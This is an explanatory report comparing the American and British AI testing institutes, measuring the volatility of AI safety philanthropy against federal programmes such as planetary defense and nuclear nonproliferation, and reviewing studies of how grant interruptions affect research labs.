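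On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That is somewhat inconsistent with dropping a subject, although bias had never been the institute's main focus.

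The institute continued its work on AI systems that might escape human control. The research agenda it published in May 2025 covers alignment, methods for controlling models that may be misaligned, and ways to strengthen safeguards against misuse. It also covers AI's influence on people, including persuasion and emotional dependence, which most people would not expect from the new name. Two months later the institute launched its research fund, the Alignment Project.

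The UK institute's leadership has changed, but far less than its American counterpart's did in 2026. Its first director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant. Adam Beaumont, who had worked on AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined early and became chief scientist. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 67 full-time equivalents in all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025.

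The institute has also kept publishing since its renaming. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested. It had already released free software for testing models in May 2024. But it doesn't release everything it learns, and its first published test results, also from May 2024, identified the five models only by colours. Like the American centre, it depends on developers for early access to models.

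Britain's institute has been stable without a law to protect it. It is part of the science and technology department, so ministers could rename, shrink or close it without Parliament repealing anything. Labour promised in 2024 to give the institute a legal basis, but no such law exists. The institute has had two advantages over the American centre: a multi-year budget plan and governments of both main parties that wanted it to grow. The political support may matter more, since a government that had lost interest could revise the plan.

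### Is the American budget one-eighth of Britain's?

The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which is a fair approximation. Britain's £66 million is worth between $86 million and $89 million at exchange rates of $1.30 to $1.35 per pound, so the American figure is closer to one-ninth. With NIST's adjusted base of $11 million, it is almost exactly one-eighth.

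The House's proposed $15 million would raise the American centre's budget to about a sixth of the British institute's, and the White House's $27 million would raise it to just under a third. Only Obernolte's withdrawn proposal of $100 million would have put the American centre ahead. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to national income, Britain spends more than 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on the centre.

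The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in government effort. NIST does other AI research outside the centre, and the centre can use experts elsewhere in government. It chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear laboratories. The centre's $10 million doesn't include those agencies' staff time. But Britain's institute also works with other agencies, and nobody has published a figure for either country that includes all this help.

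### Did the new names mark a retreat from safety?

Critics have read the renamings as a retreat from AI safety, while supporters of the institutes have seen them as a change of name that let the work continue. Stanciuc shares the critics' view of the 2025 American change, calling it "more than cosmetic". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

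In Britain, the evidence mostly supports the view that the institute only changed its label. It dropped its focus on bias and added one on crime, but its research on misuse, alignment and loss of control continued with at least as much money as before. People who worry mainly about unfair decisions by AI systems have reason to call this a retreat, but it is much harder to argue that Britain stopped working on catastrophic risks.

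The renaming of the US institute in 2025 brought more change than the renaming of the UK one. The US centre kept its tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks and its access to unreleased models, but its stated purpose moved from making AI safe and trustworthy to helping American AI succeed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and to study Chinese models for political bias. A researcher who tested models for bioweapons knowledge could have continued the same work, while one who studied misinformation had much less reason to stay.

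No one can establish whether the new name saved the American centre. It escaped the DOGE cuts before Lutnick renamed it, so the renaming can't explain that. Later events fit Carson's view better, because the same administration asked to nearly triple the centre's budget while trying to cut NIST as a whole by more than a quarter. The administration might not have requested that increase for a centre with "safety" in its name. But AI models had become much better at hacking by 2026, which is a simpler reason to spend more.

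The second American renaming is almost no evidence about the centre itself, because it followed an order that covered the whole executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By September 30, NIST's general AI page, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, though it still linked to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework".

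The centre's worst losses came between its two renamings. It was still publishing guidelines and research nine months after it became CAISI. It lost two directors and stopped releasing reports between April and August 2026, before it became CAISSI. The loss of its leaders may have contributed to the halt, or officials may have become more cautious about releasing results as public concern about AI grew. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the reason is unclear.

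## Measuring how much funding changes from year to year

Between 2025 and 2026, the nonproliferation appropriation fell by 1.2 percent, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose by 83 percent. A single year's change is weak evidence of how dependable funding is. A longer record is more informative, but the measured stability depends on the formula used and sometimes on the funder's accounting methods.

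### Five measures

Write *x*ₜ for the money in year *t* and *x*ₜ₋₁ for the money in the year before. The most familiar measure is the percentage change:

(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) / *x*ₜ₋₁

Percentages treat rises and falls unequally. A fund that doubles and then halves has changes of +100 and −50 percent, an average of +25 percent, although it is back where it started. The log change avoids this:

*g*ₜ = ln(*x*ₜ / *x*ₜ₋₁)

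Doubling gives a log change of +0.69 and halving gives −0.69, so the two cancel. For small changes, the log change almost equals the percentage change. For example, nonproliferation's fall from $2,396 million to $2,367 million is a log change of −0.012, or about −1.2%. The log of zero is undefined, so a funder that stops giving drops out of the calculation in the year it stops, which is when the change matters most to its grantees.

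The standard deviation of log changes measures how far a typical year's change is from the average change, *ḡ*. For *n* changes it is:

*σ* = √[Σ(*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)² / (*n* − 1)]

Subtracting the average yearly change removes steady growth, and what remains is the closest match to what this comparison means by funding volatility. The more common coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the yearly totals divided by their mean, doesn't remove growth.

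Suppose a donor gives $10, $20, $40 and $80 million in successive years. The coefficient of variation is 0.83, which suggests very unstable funding, but the standard deviation of the log changes is zero because giving doubles every year. If the donor instead gives $80, $40, $20 and $10 million, both measures stay the same, even though the grantees' annual funding falls by seven-eighths.

Falls therefore need their own measure. The largest fall from a peak compares each year with the highest earlier year and keeps the worst result:

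largest value of 1 − *x*ₜ / (highest earlier total)

This measure is zero for the growing donor and 87.5 percent for the shrinking one. It records only one fall, so it doesn't show how often falls happen or how long they last. A longer record also gives a funder more chances to have a bad year. Because all five measures use annual totals, none of them can detect a grant that arrives three months late.

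### A worked example

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised $33, $41, $35 and $64 million of giving in 2023 to 2026. The log changes are:

- ln(41/33) = +0.22
- ln(35/41) = −0.16
- ln(64/35) = +0.60

The three log changes add up to 0.66, so their average is 0.22, equivalent to growth of about 25 percent a year. They differ from that average by roughly 0, −0.38 and +0.38. The squares of these differences add up to 0.29. Half of that is 0.145, and its square root, 0.38, is the standard deviation.

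The fund's largest fall was 15 percent, from $41 million to $35 million. The jump in 2026 adds as much to the standard deviation as the fall in 2025, although few applicants would have seen the increase as a problem.

### The yearly totals

The table gives each funder's totals in millions of dollars. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Federal figures are for fiscal years, and "AI centre" means the US government's AI testing centre at NIST.

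| Year | Coefficient, AI safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | AI centre | Planetary defense | Nuclear nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | – | – | – | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | – | – | – | – | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | – | – | – | – | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | – | – | – | – | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | – | – | – | – | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | – | – | – | – | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | – | – | – | – | 40.5 | – |
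| 2015 | – | – | – | – | 40.0 | – |
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | 50.0 | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – | – | 60.0 | – |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 76.0 | – |
| 2019 | – | 2 | – | – | 157.0 | – |
| 2020 | – | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 33 | 6.7 | – | 135.5 | 2,490 |
| 2024 | 168 | 41 | 5.4 | up to 10 | 296.7 | 2,581 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | 1.2 | – | – | 2,396 |
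| 2026 | 1,000 (expected) | 64 | 0.7 (incomplete) | up to 10 | about 338 | 2,367 |

Coefficient's figures come from Coefficient itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures come from Manifund and, for the years before 2023, from a copy of the fund's homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, an online database. The fund's figures add up to $216 million, which matches the lifetime total it reports. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and its later figures come from Manifund.

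The asteroid figures through 2019 come from Dreier. His table continues to 2024, but the 2020 figure is a House proposal and the later ones are projections, so the table above omits them. The asteroid figure for 2023 comes from NASA's inspector general, and the one for 2024 comes from NASA. The nonproliferation figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Nikitin, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from the National Nuclear Security Administration.

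Adjusting for inflation means subtracting each year's inflation from that year's log change. If prices rise by 3 percent every year, every log change is about 0.03 lower, so the standard deviation stays the same but declines in funding become larger. The calculations below use US consumer prices, with inflation of about 2.9 percent in 2024, 2.7 percent in 2025 and an assumed 3 percent in 2026. Each pair of results lists the figure in ordinary dollars first and the inflation-adjusted figure second.

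| Funder and period | Number of changes | Standard deviation of log changes | Coefficient of variation | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, 2024–2026 | 2 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.84 | none / none |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019–2026 | 7 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 20% / 26% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023–2026 | 3 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 15% / 17% |
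| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 82% / 83% |
| Planetary defense, 2008–2019 | 11 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 1.08 / 1.04 | 1% / 1% |
| Nonproliferation, 2023–2026 | 3 | 0.055 / 0.054 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 8% / 13% |

The AI centre isn't in this table because it has only two figures, two years apart, and both are ceilings.

The nonproliferation budget is the steadiest, with a standard deviation about a seventh of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's over the same four years. Inflation also matters most for this budget, because a small yearly loss of purchasing power is large relative to its other changes. But the budget is big enough that a small percentage of it is still a lot of money. The cut in 2025 was $185 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2024.

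More surprisingly, the planetary defense budget has a standard deviation not much below the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent figure, and the highest coefficient of variation in the table. Unlike the others, though, nearly all its movement was upward. It fell only once in eleven yearly changes, by 1 percent.

That good record ends in 2019. By 2023, with DART finished, the asteroid budget was 14 percent lower than in 2019, or 28 percent lower after inflation. The true fall from the peak could be larger, since the missing years may include a higher total. The 77 percent drop that NASA plans after NEO Surveyor's launch is almost the same size as the Long-Term Future Fund's 78 percent fall in 2025, but a formula that uses only yearly totals cannot show that the first comes from finishing a telescope and the second from a failing fund.

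Coefficient's 0.22 deserves little weight because it is based on only two changes, and the second depends on a year that hasn't ended. With two changes, the standard deviation is the difference between them divided by √2. The result would fall to 0.06 if Coefficient committed $800 million in 2026 instead of $1 billion, and rise to 0.35 if it committed $1.2 billion.

### How accounting changes the answer

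Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact in 2025 covers three years. If the whole grant is counted in 2025, BlueDot's funding from it appears to fall from $25.6 million to zero for the next two years. Spread evenly, the grant is worth about $8.5 million a year.

For example, a donor might give $10 million in one-year grants every year and add one grant like BlueDot's in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Standard deviation of log changes |
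|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant booked in 2025 | 10.0 | 35.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.27 |
| Grant spread over three years | 10.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.36 |

Both rows describe the same grants, but the first makes it look as if the donor cut its giving by 72 percent in 2026. The second row could also mislead, because it assumes equal yearly instalments and can't show what happens in 2028 if the donor doesn't renew.

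Like BlueDot's grant, Coefficient's $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025 covers three years, according to a grant record copied by Longterm Wiki (2026). If Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 includes both grants in full, they make up 15 percent of it, and two-thirds of the money in them is for later years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found that Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while the median was $257,000. A few large grants, and the dates on them, can therefore change a year's total substantially.

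Late publication of grants usually makes funding in the latest year look lower than it was. By mid-October 2026, the public list for Coefficient's main AI fund showed $324.3 million for 2025 and $240.6 million for 2026, an apparent fall of 26 percent. Manifund names three grants that were missing from the 2026 list: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute. If all three belong to that fund, its 2026 total was already 48 percent higher than its 2025 total, with more than two months of the year left.

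Incomplete data for the latest year can make funding appear to fall. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined several grant databases, removed duplicate entries and adjusted for inflation. Where a funder had published only half a year of grants, it doubled the total. The result seemed to show that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Commenters then pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more in 2025 than estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. A revision added the new figures and withdrew the conclusion.

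Small funds have the same problem. In late 2026 the public database showed $0.3 million of Long-Term Future Fund grants for the year. Two weeks later, after seven back-dated grants were added, it showed $0.69 million. A separate payout chart from EA Funds, which ran the fund, showed $1.52 million. Compared with $1.2 million in 2025, those figures mean a fall of 75 percent, a fall of 43 percent or a rise of 27 percent. The rise may not be real, because that comparison mixes two kinds of record. Since the 2026 total is so uncertain, the calculations above stop at 2025 for this fund.

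The year recorded for a grant can also change. In mid-September 2026, Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks listed $97.0 million in grants for 2025. Two weeks later it listed $85.0 million, probably because somebody had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Joining two records that count different things can distort the result even more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. Coefficient's own 2024 figure, $168 million, is more than twice as high, partly because it includes security and fieldbuilding. Using the overview for 2023 and 2024 and Coefficient's figures after that would make a longer series, but the standard deviation would be 0.69 instead of 0.22, mostly because the series would switch definitions between 2024 and 2025.

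The overview likewise counts $19.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, but the fund's homepage lists $41 million. Using the lower figure increases the fund's standard deviation since 2023 from 0.38 to 0.63 and its largest fall from 15 to 40 percent. The homepage is probably the better guide to the fund's total giving because it uses the same method for every year.

Some of that giving goes to causes other than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of the fund's $34.3 million in 2025 went to AI. Including the other causes would distort the result only if AI's share moved a lot from one year to the next, because a constant share cancels out of a log change.

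### Promises, requests and payments

Some promised funding is conditional. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund awards some organisations matching pledges, which it pays only if they raise money elsewhere. In its 2026 round, the model-testing group METR received $775,000 outright and a matching pledge of $1,426,000. METR's income from the fund could therefore range from $775,000 to about $2.2 million, depending on how much it raises from other donors.

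The fund's 2026 total is also not final, because three smaller rounds totaling an estimated $6–12 million were still undecided in November. If the homepage figure excludes them and they add $12 million, the standard deviation since 2023 rises to 0.47.

For federal programmes, the worst mistake is to use the President's budget requests instead of the money programmes actually received. Dreier lists both for planetary defense from 2008 to 2019. The log changes in the requests have a standard deviation of 0.59, almost twice the 0.32 for actual funding. Much of the difference comes from 2011, when the request jumped more than fivefold but the actual increase took two years to arrive. Using the requests would make the asteroid budget look about as volatile as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving since 2019.

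Even enacted sums can move in the opposite direction from the work they pay for, because Congress covers some nonproliferation work with leftover money.

| Nonproliferation, millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New appropriation | 2,490 | 2,581 | 2,396 | 2,367 |
| Leftover money used | 123 | 20 | 0 | 49 |
| Work funded | 2,613 | 2,601 | 2,396 | 2,416 |

In 2024 the appropriation rose by 3.7 percent, but funded work fell slightly. In 2026 the appropriation fell, but funded work rose by 0.8 percent. The standard deviation is about 0.05 by either measure, so the account still counts as steady, but anyone who infers a policy choice from the direction of a 1 percent change could easily mistake an increase for a cut, or the reverse.

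Spending can also vary more than appropriations. In 2026, the appropriation for NIST's AI work rose 10 percent, a log change of +0.09, while planned obligations rose 83 percent, a log change of +0.61. If donors published their payments alongside their commitments, some would probably show a similar gap.

Some of the private figures are guesses. *Announcing Trace* explains that Manifund's grants database fills in missing amounts with estimates and labels them as such. The database itemises only 9 percent of the $47 million it records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a fast-moving fund with several donors. Its totals for that fund, $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, are useful for judging the size of the field but not for measuring volatility.

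### What the numbers can support

With only three or four years of data, chance can strongly affect the measured variation. If the log changes were independent and normally distributed, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three recent changes would be compatible with a true standard deviation between about 0.2 and 2.4. For nonproliferation, the range is about 0.03 to 0.35. Planetary defense has eleven changes, so its range is proportionally narrower, at 0.22 to 0.56.

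The ranges for the fund and the nonproliferation account overlap a little. Under the same assumptions, two equally volatile funders would show a gap this wide only about 4 percent of the time. But Jones and Baumgartner found that budgets go through long quiet periods with occasional very large changes, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption that yearly changes follow a bell curve. The four years of nonproliferation data may have fallen in one of those quiet periods.

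Adding funders together also makes money look steadier than it is for any one of them. Suppose all donors are equally volatile, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and change their giving independently. The standard deviation of their combined giving is then approximately:

*σ* × √*H*

where *H* is the Herfindahl index of donor concentration. With *σ* = 0.40 and the 2026 index of 0.33, the combined figure is 0.23, even though no individual donor has become any steadier.

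The independence assumption is generous, because several large AI safety donors own shares in AI companies. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two donors' changes, the formula becomes:

*σ* × √[*H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure rises from 0.23 to 0.33, so most of the benefit of having several donors disappears.

Real totals hide individual losses in the same way. From 2024 to 2025, the combined giving of Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund rose by 81 percent, although two of the three gave less. A sum like this may also count some money twice. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* notes that the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, nearly half of what the fund granted that year.

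The federal totals also obscure larger cuts to parts of each budget. Nonproliferation's total fell by 8 percent from 2024 to 2026, but its program for removing and reducing weapons-usable material lost 34 percent and its construction budget lost 87 percent. In 2018 NASA's planetary defense budget grew by 27 percent, while the asteroid search within it shrank by 20 percent, from $43.9 million to $35 million. Astronomers who depended on the search money had a worse year than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees did in 2025, judging by most measures of the fund's grants.

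Comparing one private fund with a whole national programme is therefore somewhat unfair. It would be better to compare the Survival and Flourishing Fund with a single programme inside the nonproliferation account, and the whole account with all AI safety funding. Manifund's list would be the natural source for the whole field, but it has totals only for 2025 and 2026. Those two totals give only one log change, +1.19, and calculating a standard deviation requires at least two.

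None of the corrections above would make the Long-Term Future Fund as steady as the nonproliferation account. The ranking of planetary defense and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is much less certain, because a different choice of years or records could reverse it. Those two differ most clearly in how often their funding fell. The planetary defense budget fell in one of eleven year-to-year changes through 2019, by 1 percent, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund fell in two of seven, by 20 and 15 percent.

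## What funding interruptions do to research

A laboratory can lose staff when a grant arrives late, even if its total funding for the year stays the same. The best measurements come from American biomedical research, where universities keep payroll records for each grant and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes the dates on which grants begin and end. Nobody appears to have made similar measurements for AI safety, so most claims about interruptions in that field rely on analogy.

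### From a late grant to an empty bench

Laboratories spend their grants mostly on people, so they can't save much by buying fewer supplies. Laboratories that depend on one main NIH grant spend a median of $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on purchases, according to *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024).

A laboratory that expects to run short of money can start by hiring fewer people. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer at the University of California, San Diego, still had several federal grants in 2026, but delays made him draw on royalties and gifts from companies. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports that he let his team shrink from 18 people to 12 as members left, and that he hired one postdoctoral researcher instead of his usual four.

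People may also leave before the money runs out. Tham and colleagues interviewed six laboratory heads whose NIH funding had lapsed. At one laboratory, a union contract required six months' warning to staff whose funding wasn't yet secure, which gave them reason to look for other jobs even if the renewal later came on time. Another laboratory lost a technician, who was already working elsewhere when the money arrived. Universities sometimes lend money to cover a gap, but the laboratory heads expected the loans to be too small to save anyone's job.

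A team that loses staff produces less data, which weakens its next grant application and can lead to further losses. Replacements also have to learn methods that their predecessors may never have written down.

Restarting a project can cost more than continuing it would have, as happened when NEO Surveyor had to renegotiate its contracts. The studies of laboratories measure numbers of people and papers, but not the cost of rebuilding a team.

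### When NIH pays late

A laboratory that loses its grant may have been doing weaker work, so comparing it with one that kept its grant would exaggerate the effect of losing the money. Tham and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying only R01 grants that NIH eventually renewed. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory and usually lasts four or five years before the holder must apply for renewal.

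Between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth of renewed R01s had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and the median length of those gaps was 88 days. Tham and colleagues linked payroll records from 33 universities to tax records and followed about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each had a single R01. They compared how careers changed after the old grant expired in laboratories with and without a gap. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the two groups but assumes that their careers would otherwise have followed similar paths.

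The table shows the results for single-R01 laboratories. "Out of US work" means a person had no US earnings in the tax and employment records, whether or not they were looking for a job.

| Group | Added chance of being out of US work | Share of those people who left the country |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 percentage points | about half |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 points | 70% |
| Born in the US | 3.5 points | 30% |
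| Born abroad | about half the figure for the US-born | nearly all |
| Faculty | no effect found | – |

Across all lab members, interruptions raised the share of people not working in the US by almost 40 percent, and the increase lasted at least five years. Interrupted labs had about eight people each, so that is one extra person not working in the US for every four interruptions. Most of these people also seem to have left research. About 87 percent of them published less than before, including 96 percent of the graduate students and postdocs.

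People who stayed in US jobs earned about 20 percent less than colleagues without a funding gap. They also changed jobs more often within universities, which suggests some had taken whatever job they could find.

A second R01 grant protected laboratory staff from a funding gap. Among 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01, a gap had no measurable effect on jobs or pay, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. The laboratory head could move salaries to the other grant until the late funding arrived.

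Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. When a grant expires, a laboratory usually doesn't know whether the wait will last five weeks or five months, so staff have to make decisions before they find out.

The interrupted laboratories could still have been weaker in some way, since the chance of a gap rose by 12 percentage points each time an applicant had to resubmit a renewal. But the results held when the researchers compared grants with the same number of resubmissions, and the interrupted single-R01 laboratories had published more beforehand, about 12 papers a year compared with 9 for the uninterrupted ones.

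The study probably understates the harm of unstable funding. It leaves out laboratories whose grants were never renewed, and its comparison group also faced uncertainty before renewal. But late renewals accounted for only about 5 percent of the people in the sample who were not employed in the US, and young scientists leave research for many other reasons.

Some of these gaps occur because Congress finishes the budget late. From 1998 to 2018, new and renewed NIH grants tended to start later in years when this happened, while grants in the middle of their terms were unaffected. A laboratory can therefore be left waiting for its renewal even when a stopgap law keeps the agency open.

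### When a whole field loses money

Larger cuts change what researchers produce as well as whether they stay. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) identified 61 federal programmes in which funding for a narrow field suddenly fell by at least 40 percent. Funding usually recovered in less than three years. The study followed about 18,000 people on research payrolls at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, and compared those whose field had a cut with those whose field never did.

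The researchers' own federal funding fell by about 28 percent and stayed down even after their field's total recovered. Only those without a recent grant were harmed, because they needed new money when little was available. Affected researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the decline tended to be in more basic and more highly cited work. The year-by-year estimates for publications are noisy, so the 15 percent figure is less certain than the fall in funding.

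The cuts lowered the chance of working at a university by about 30 percent, from an average of one in two. They also lowered the annual chance of starting a high-tech company by 0.18 percentage points, from 0.23 percent.

By contrast, the yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled from 0.23 percent. Babina and colleagues attribute this to replacement money from companies, which rose by 29 percent in fields that received any. It covered part of the loss, so researchers' total funding fell by only 14 percent. But more than 40 percent of the patents owned by private firms belonged to a firm that funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. The extra patents also tended to be of lower quality.

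Babina and colleagues found no significant effect on pay, unlike Tham and colleagues. The two studies examined different funding events, and the 20 percent loss of earnings in Tham and colleagues' NIH study applies only to people who worked in the US every year after the gap. Both studies found that people left universities, so that finding is better supported than the loss of earnings.

The effects of a cut can take decades to appear. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the US military's withdrawal from university research. Military funding for this research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Universities trained fewer PhDs, and fewer of those entered defense companies. In the technologies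 most exposed to the cuts, science-based defense patents rose at first, so the cuts might have looked beneficial after five years, but the patents then went into a long decline.

### Longer grants and faster growth

In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, supported scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and it gave scientists it dropped time to wind down. NIH grants paid for a specified project and were harder to renew after a failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, weighting the award winners so that their past record resembled that of the HHMI scientists.

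The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers after their appointments and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which fits the idea that scientists with secure funding take more risks.

HHMI's judges may have recognised promise that past papers didn't show. Its scientists also received generous funding and HHMI's prestige along with longer grants. The study is therefore good evidence that the whole package helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grant length.

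Funding that grows too quickly can also cause trouble later. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied how the doubling of NIH's budget, which ended in 2003, affected scientists. They concluded that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused substantial adjustment problems and left old problems with scientific careers unsolved. When awards became scarcer, scientists submitted more proposals, which put more pressure on reviewers.

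A budget that stops growing hurts newcomers because it leaves less money for new grants. Suppose an agency makes four-year grants with equal yearly payments, and its budget has grown by 15 percent a year to $100 million. About $30 million of that goes to grants in their first year. If the budget then stays at $100 million, the agency can start new grants only with money from those that have just ended. Those grants began when the budget was much smaller, so they free up only about $20 million, and funding for new grants falls by a third.

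Young scientists are more likely to need a first grant in such a year. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a grant to younger scientists buys more because they can use the skills they gain for another 20 years or so of research. The doubling of the NIH budget happened once and affected everyone, so Freeman and Van Reenen had no unaffected comparison group. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the doubling didn't seem to produce a dramatic burst of high-quality research.

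### Scientists who lose a grant and do well

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found in 2011 that winning an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They compared applicants whose scores fell just above or below the funding cutoff, where winning was partly luck.

Missing out on a grant can even seem to help a scientist's later work. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. Those who narrowly missed later published as many papers each as those who narrowly won. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by those who missed were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

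That comparison includes only people who kept applying for or receiving NIH grants. Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the least determined or least able scientists left, the average performance of those who remained would rise even if nobody learned anything from failing.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing winners from the sample until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed winners with many papers but few hits, which made the remaining winners look as good as possible. The near-miss group still did better. Survivorship may therefore explain some of the gap on the measures they used, but it can't explain all of it.

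The rejected applicants as a group may not have lost many hits. The group had 11.2 percent fewer active scientists a year after the decision. On the crude assumption that everyone who left produced nothing, its hit rate falls from 16.1 percent to 14.3 percent (16.1 × 0.888), which is still slightly above the winners' 13.3 percent. It is therefore hard to argue from citations alone that the rejections damaged science.

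Losing a grant competition has a small effect in large part because applicants find other funding. The average R01 in the study by Wang and colleagues was worth $1.3 million over five years, but the near-miss group received only $0.27 million less per person from NIH in that time than the winners, so many of them must have won another NIH grant soon afterwards. Jacob and Lefgren's losing applicants could also find money elsewhere, so their comparison measures the effect of losing one grant, which is much smaller than the effect of having no money.

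These results conflict less with Tham and colleagues' study of late renewals than they seem to. Jacob and Lefgren, like Wang and colleagues, followed the scientists who applied for the grants. Tham and colleagues also found no effect on faculty jobs, and nearly all of the few faculty who left US jobs kept publishing at similar rates. Counting a professor's papers doesn't show whether postdocs and technicians left. A rejected proposal also differs from a stopped project, since an applicant may not yet have hired anyone to do the work.

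### The 2025 terminations

The Trump administration's grant terminations hit many laboratories at once. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, counted 2,291 terminated NIH grants and $2.45 billion in withdrawn funding. NIH froze another 1,534 grants mid-project between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). The cuts disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers.

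Replacement money was harder to find in 2025 than it had been for scientists who narrowly missed a grant in the 1990s. NIH applications rose by 12.9 percent while success rates fell by 29.6 percent (Scientific American, 2026). If both figures are relative changes, about a fifth fewer applications succeeded. In at least one field, private foundations couldn't cope with the sudden influx of researchers, some of whom changed subject to keep supporting their students (*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, 2026).

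Courts and agencies later restored some of the money. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, 35 percent said all their funding had returned after initial cuts, 26 percent said some had, and 27 percent said none had (Healthcare Brew, *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?*, 2026). But a project may not recover even if its grant is restored. Studies that recruit patients depend on local trust, and CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) relays a warning that even a temporary stop-work order can damage relationships built over years.

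Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, estimates that losing his funding set his laboratory back a decade. He is 60 and no longer has his team. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) quotes him saying the loss is "probably not recoverable" at his career stage. A younger biologist could take over the laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

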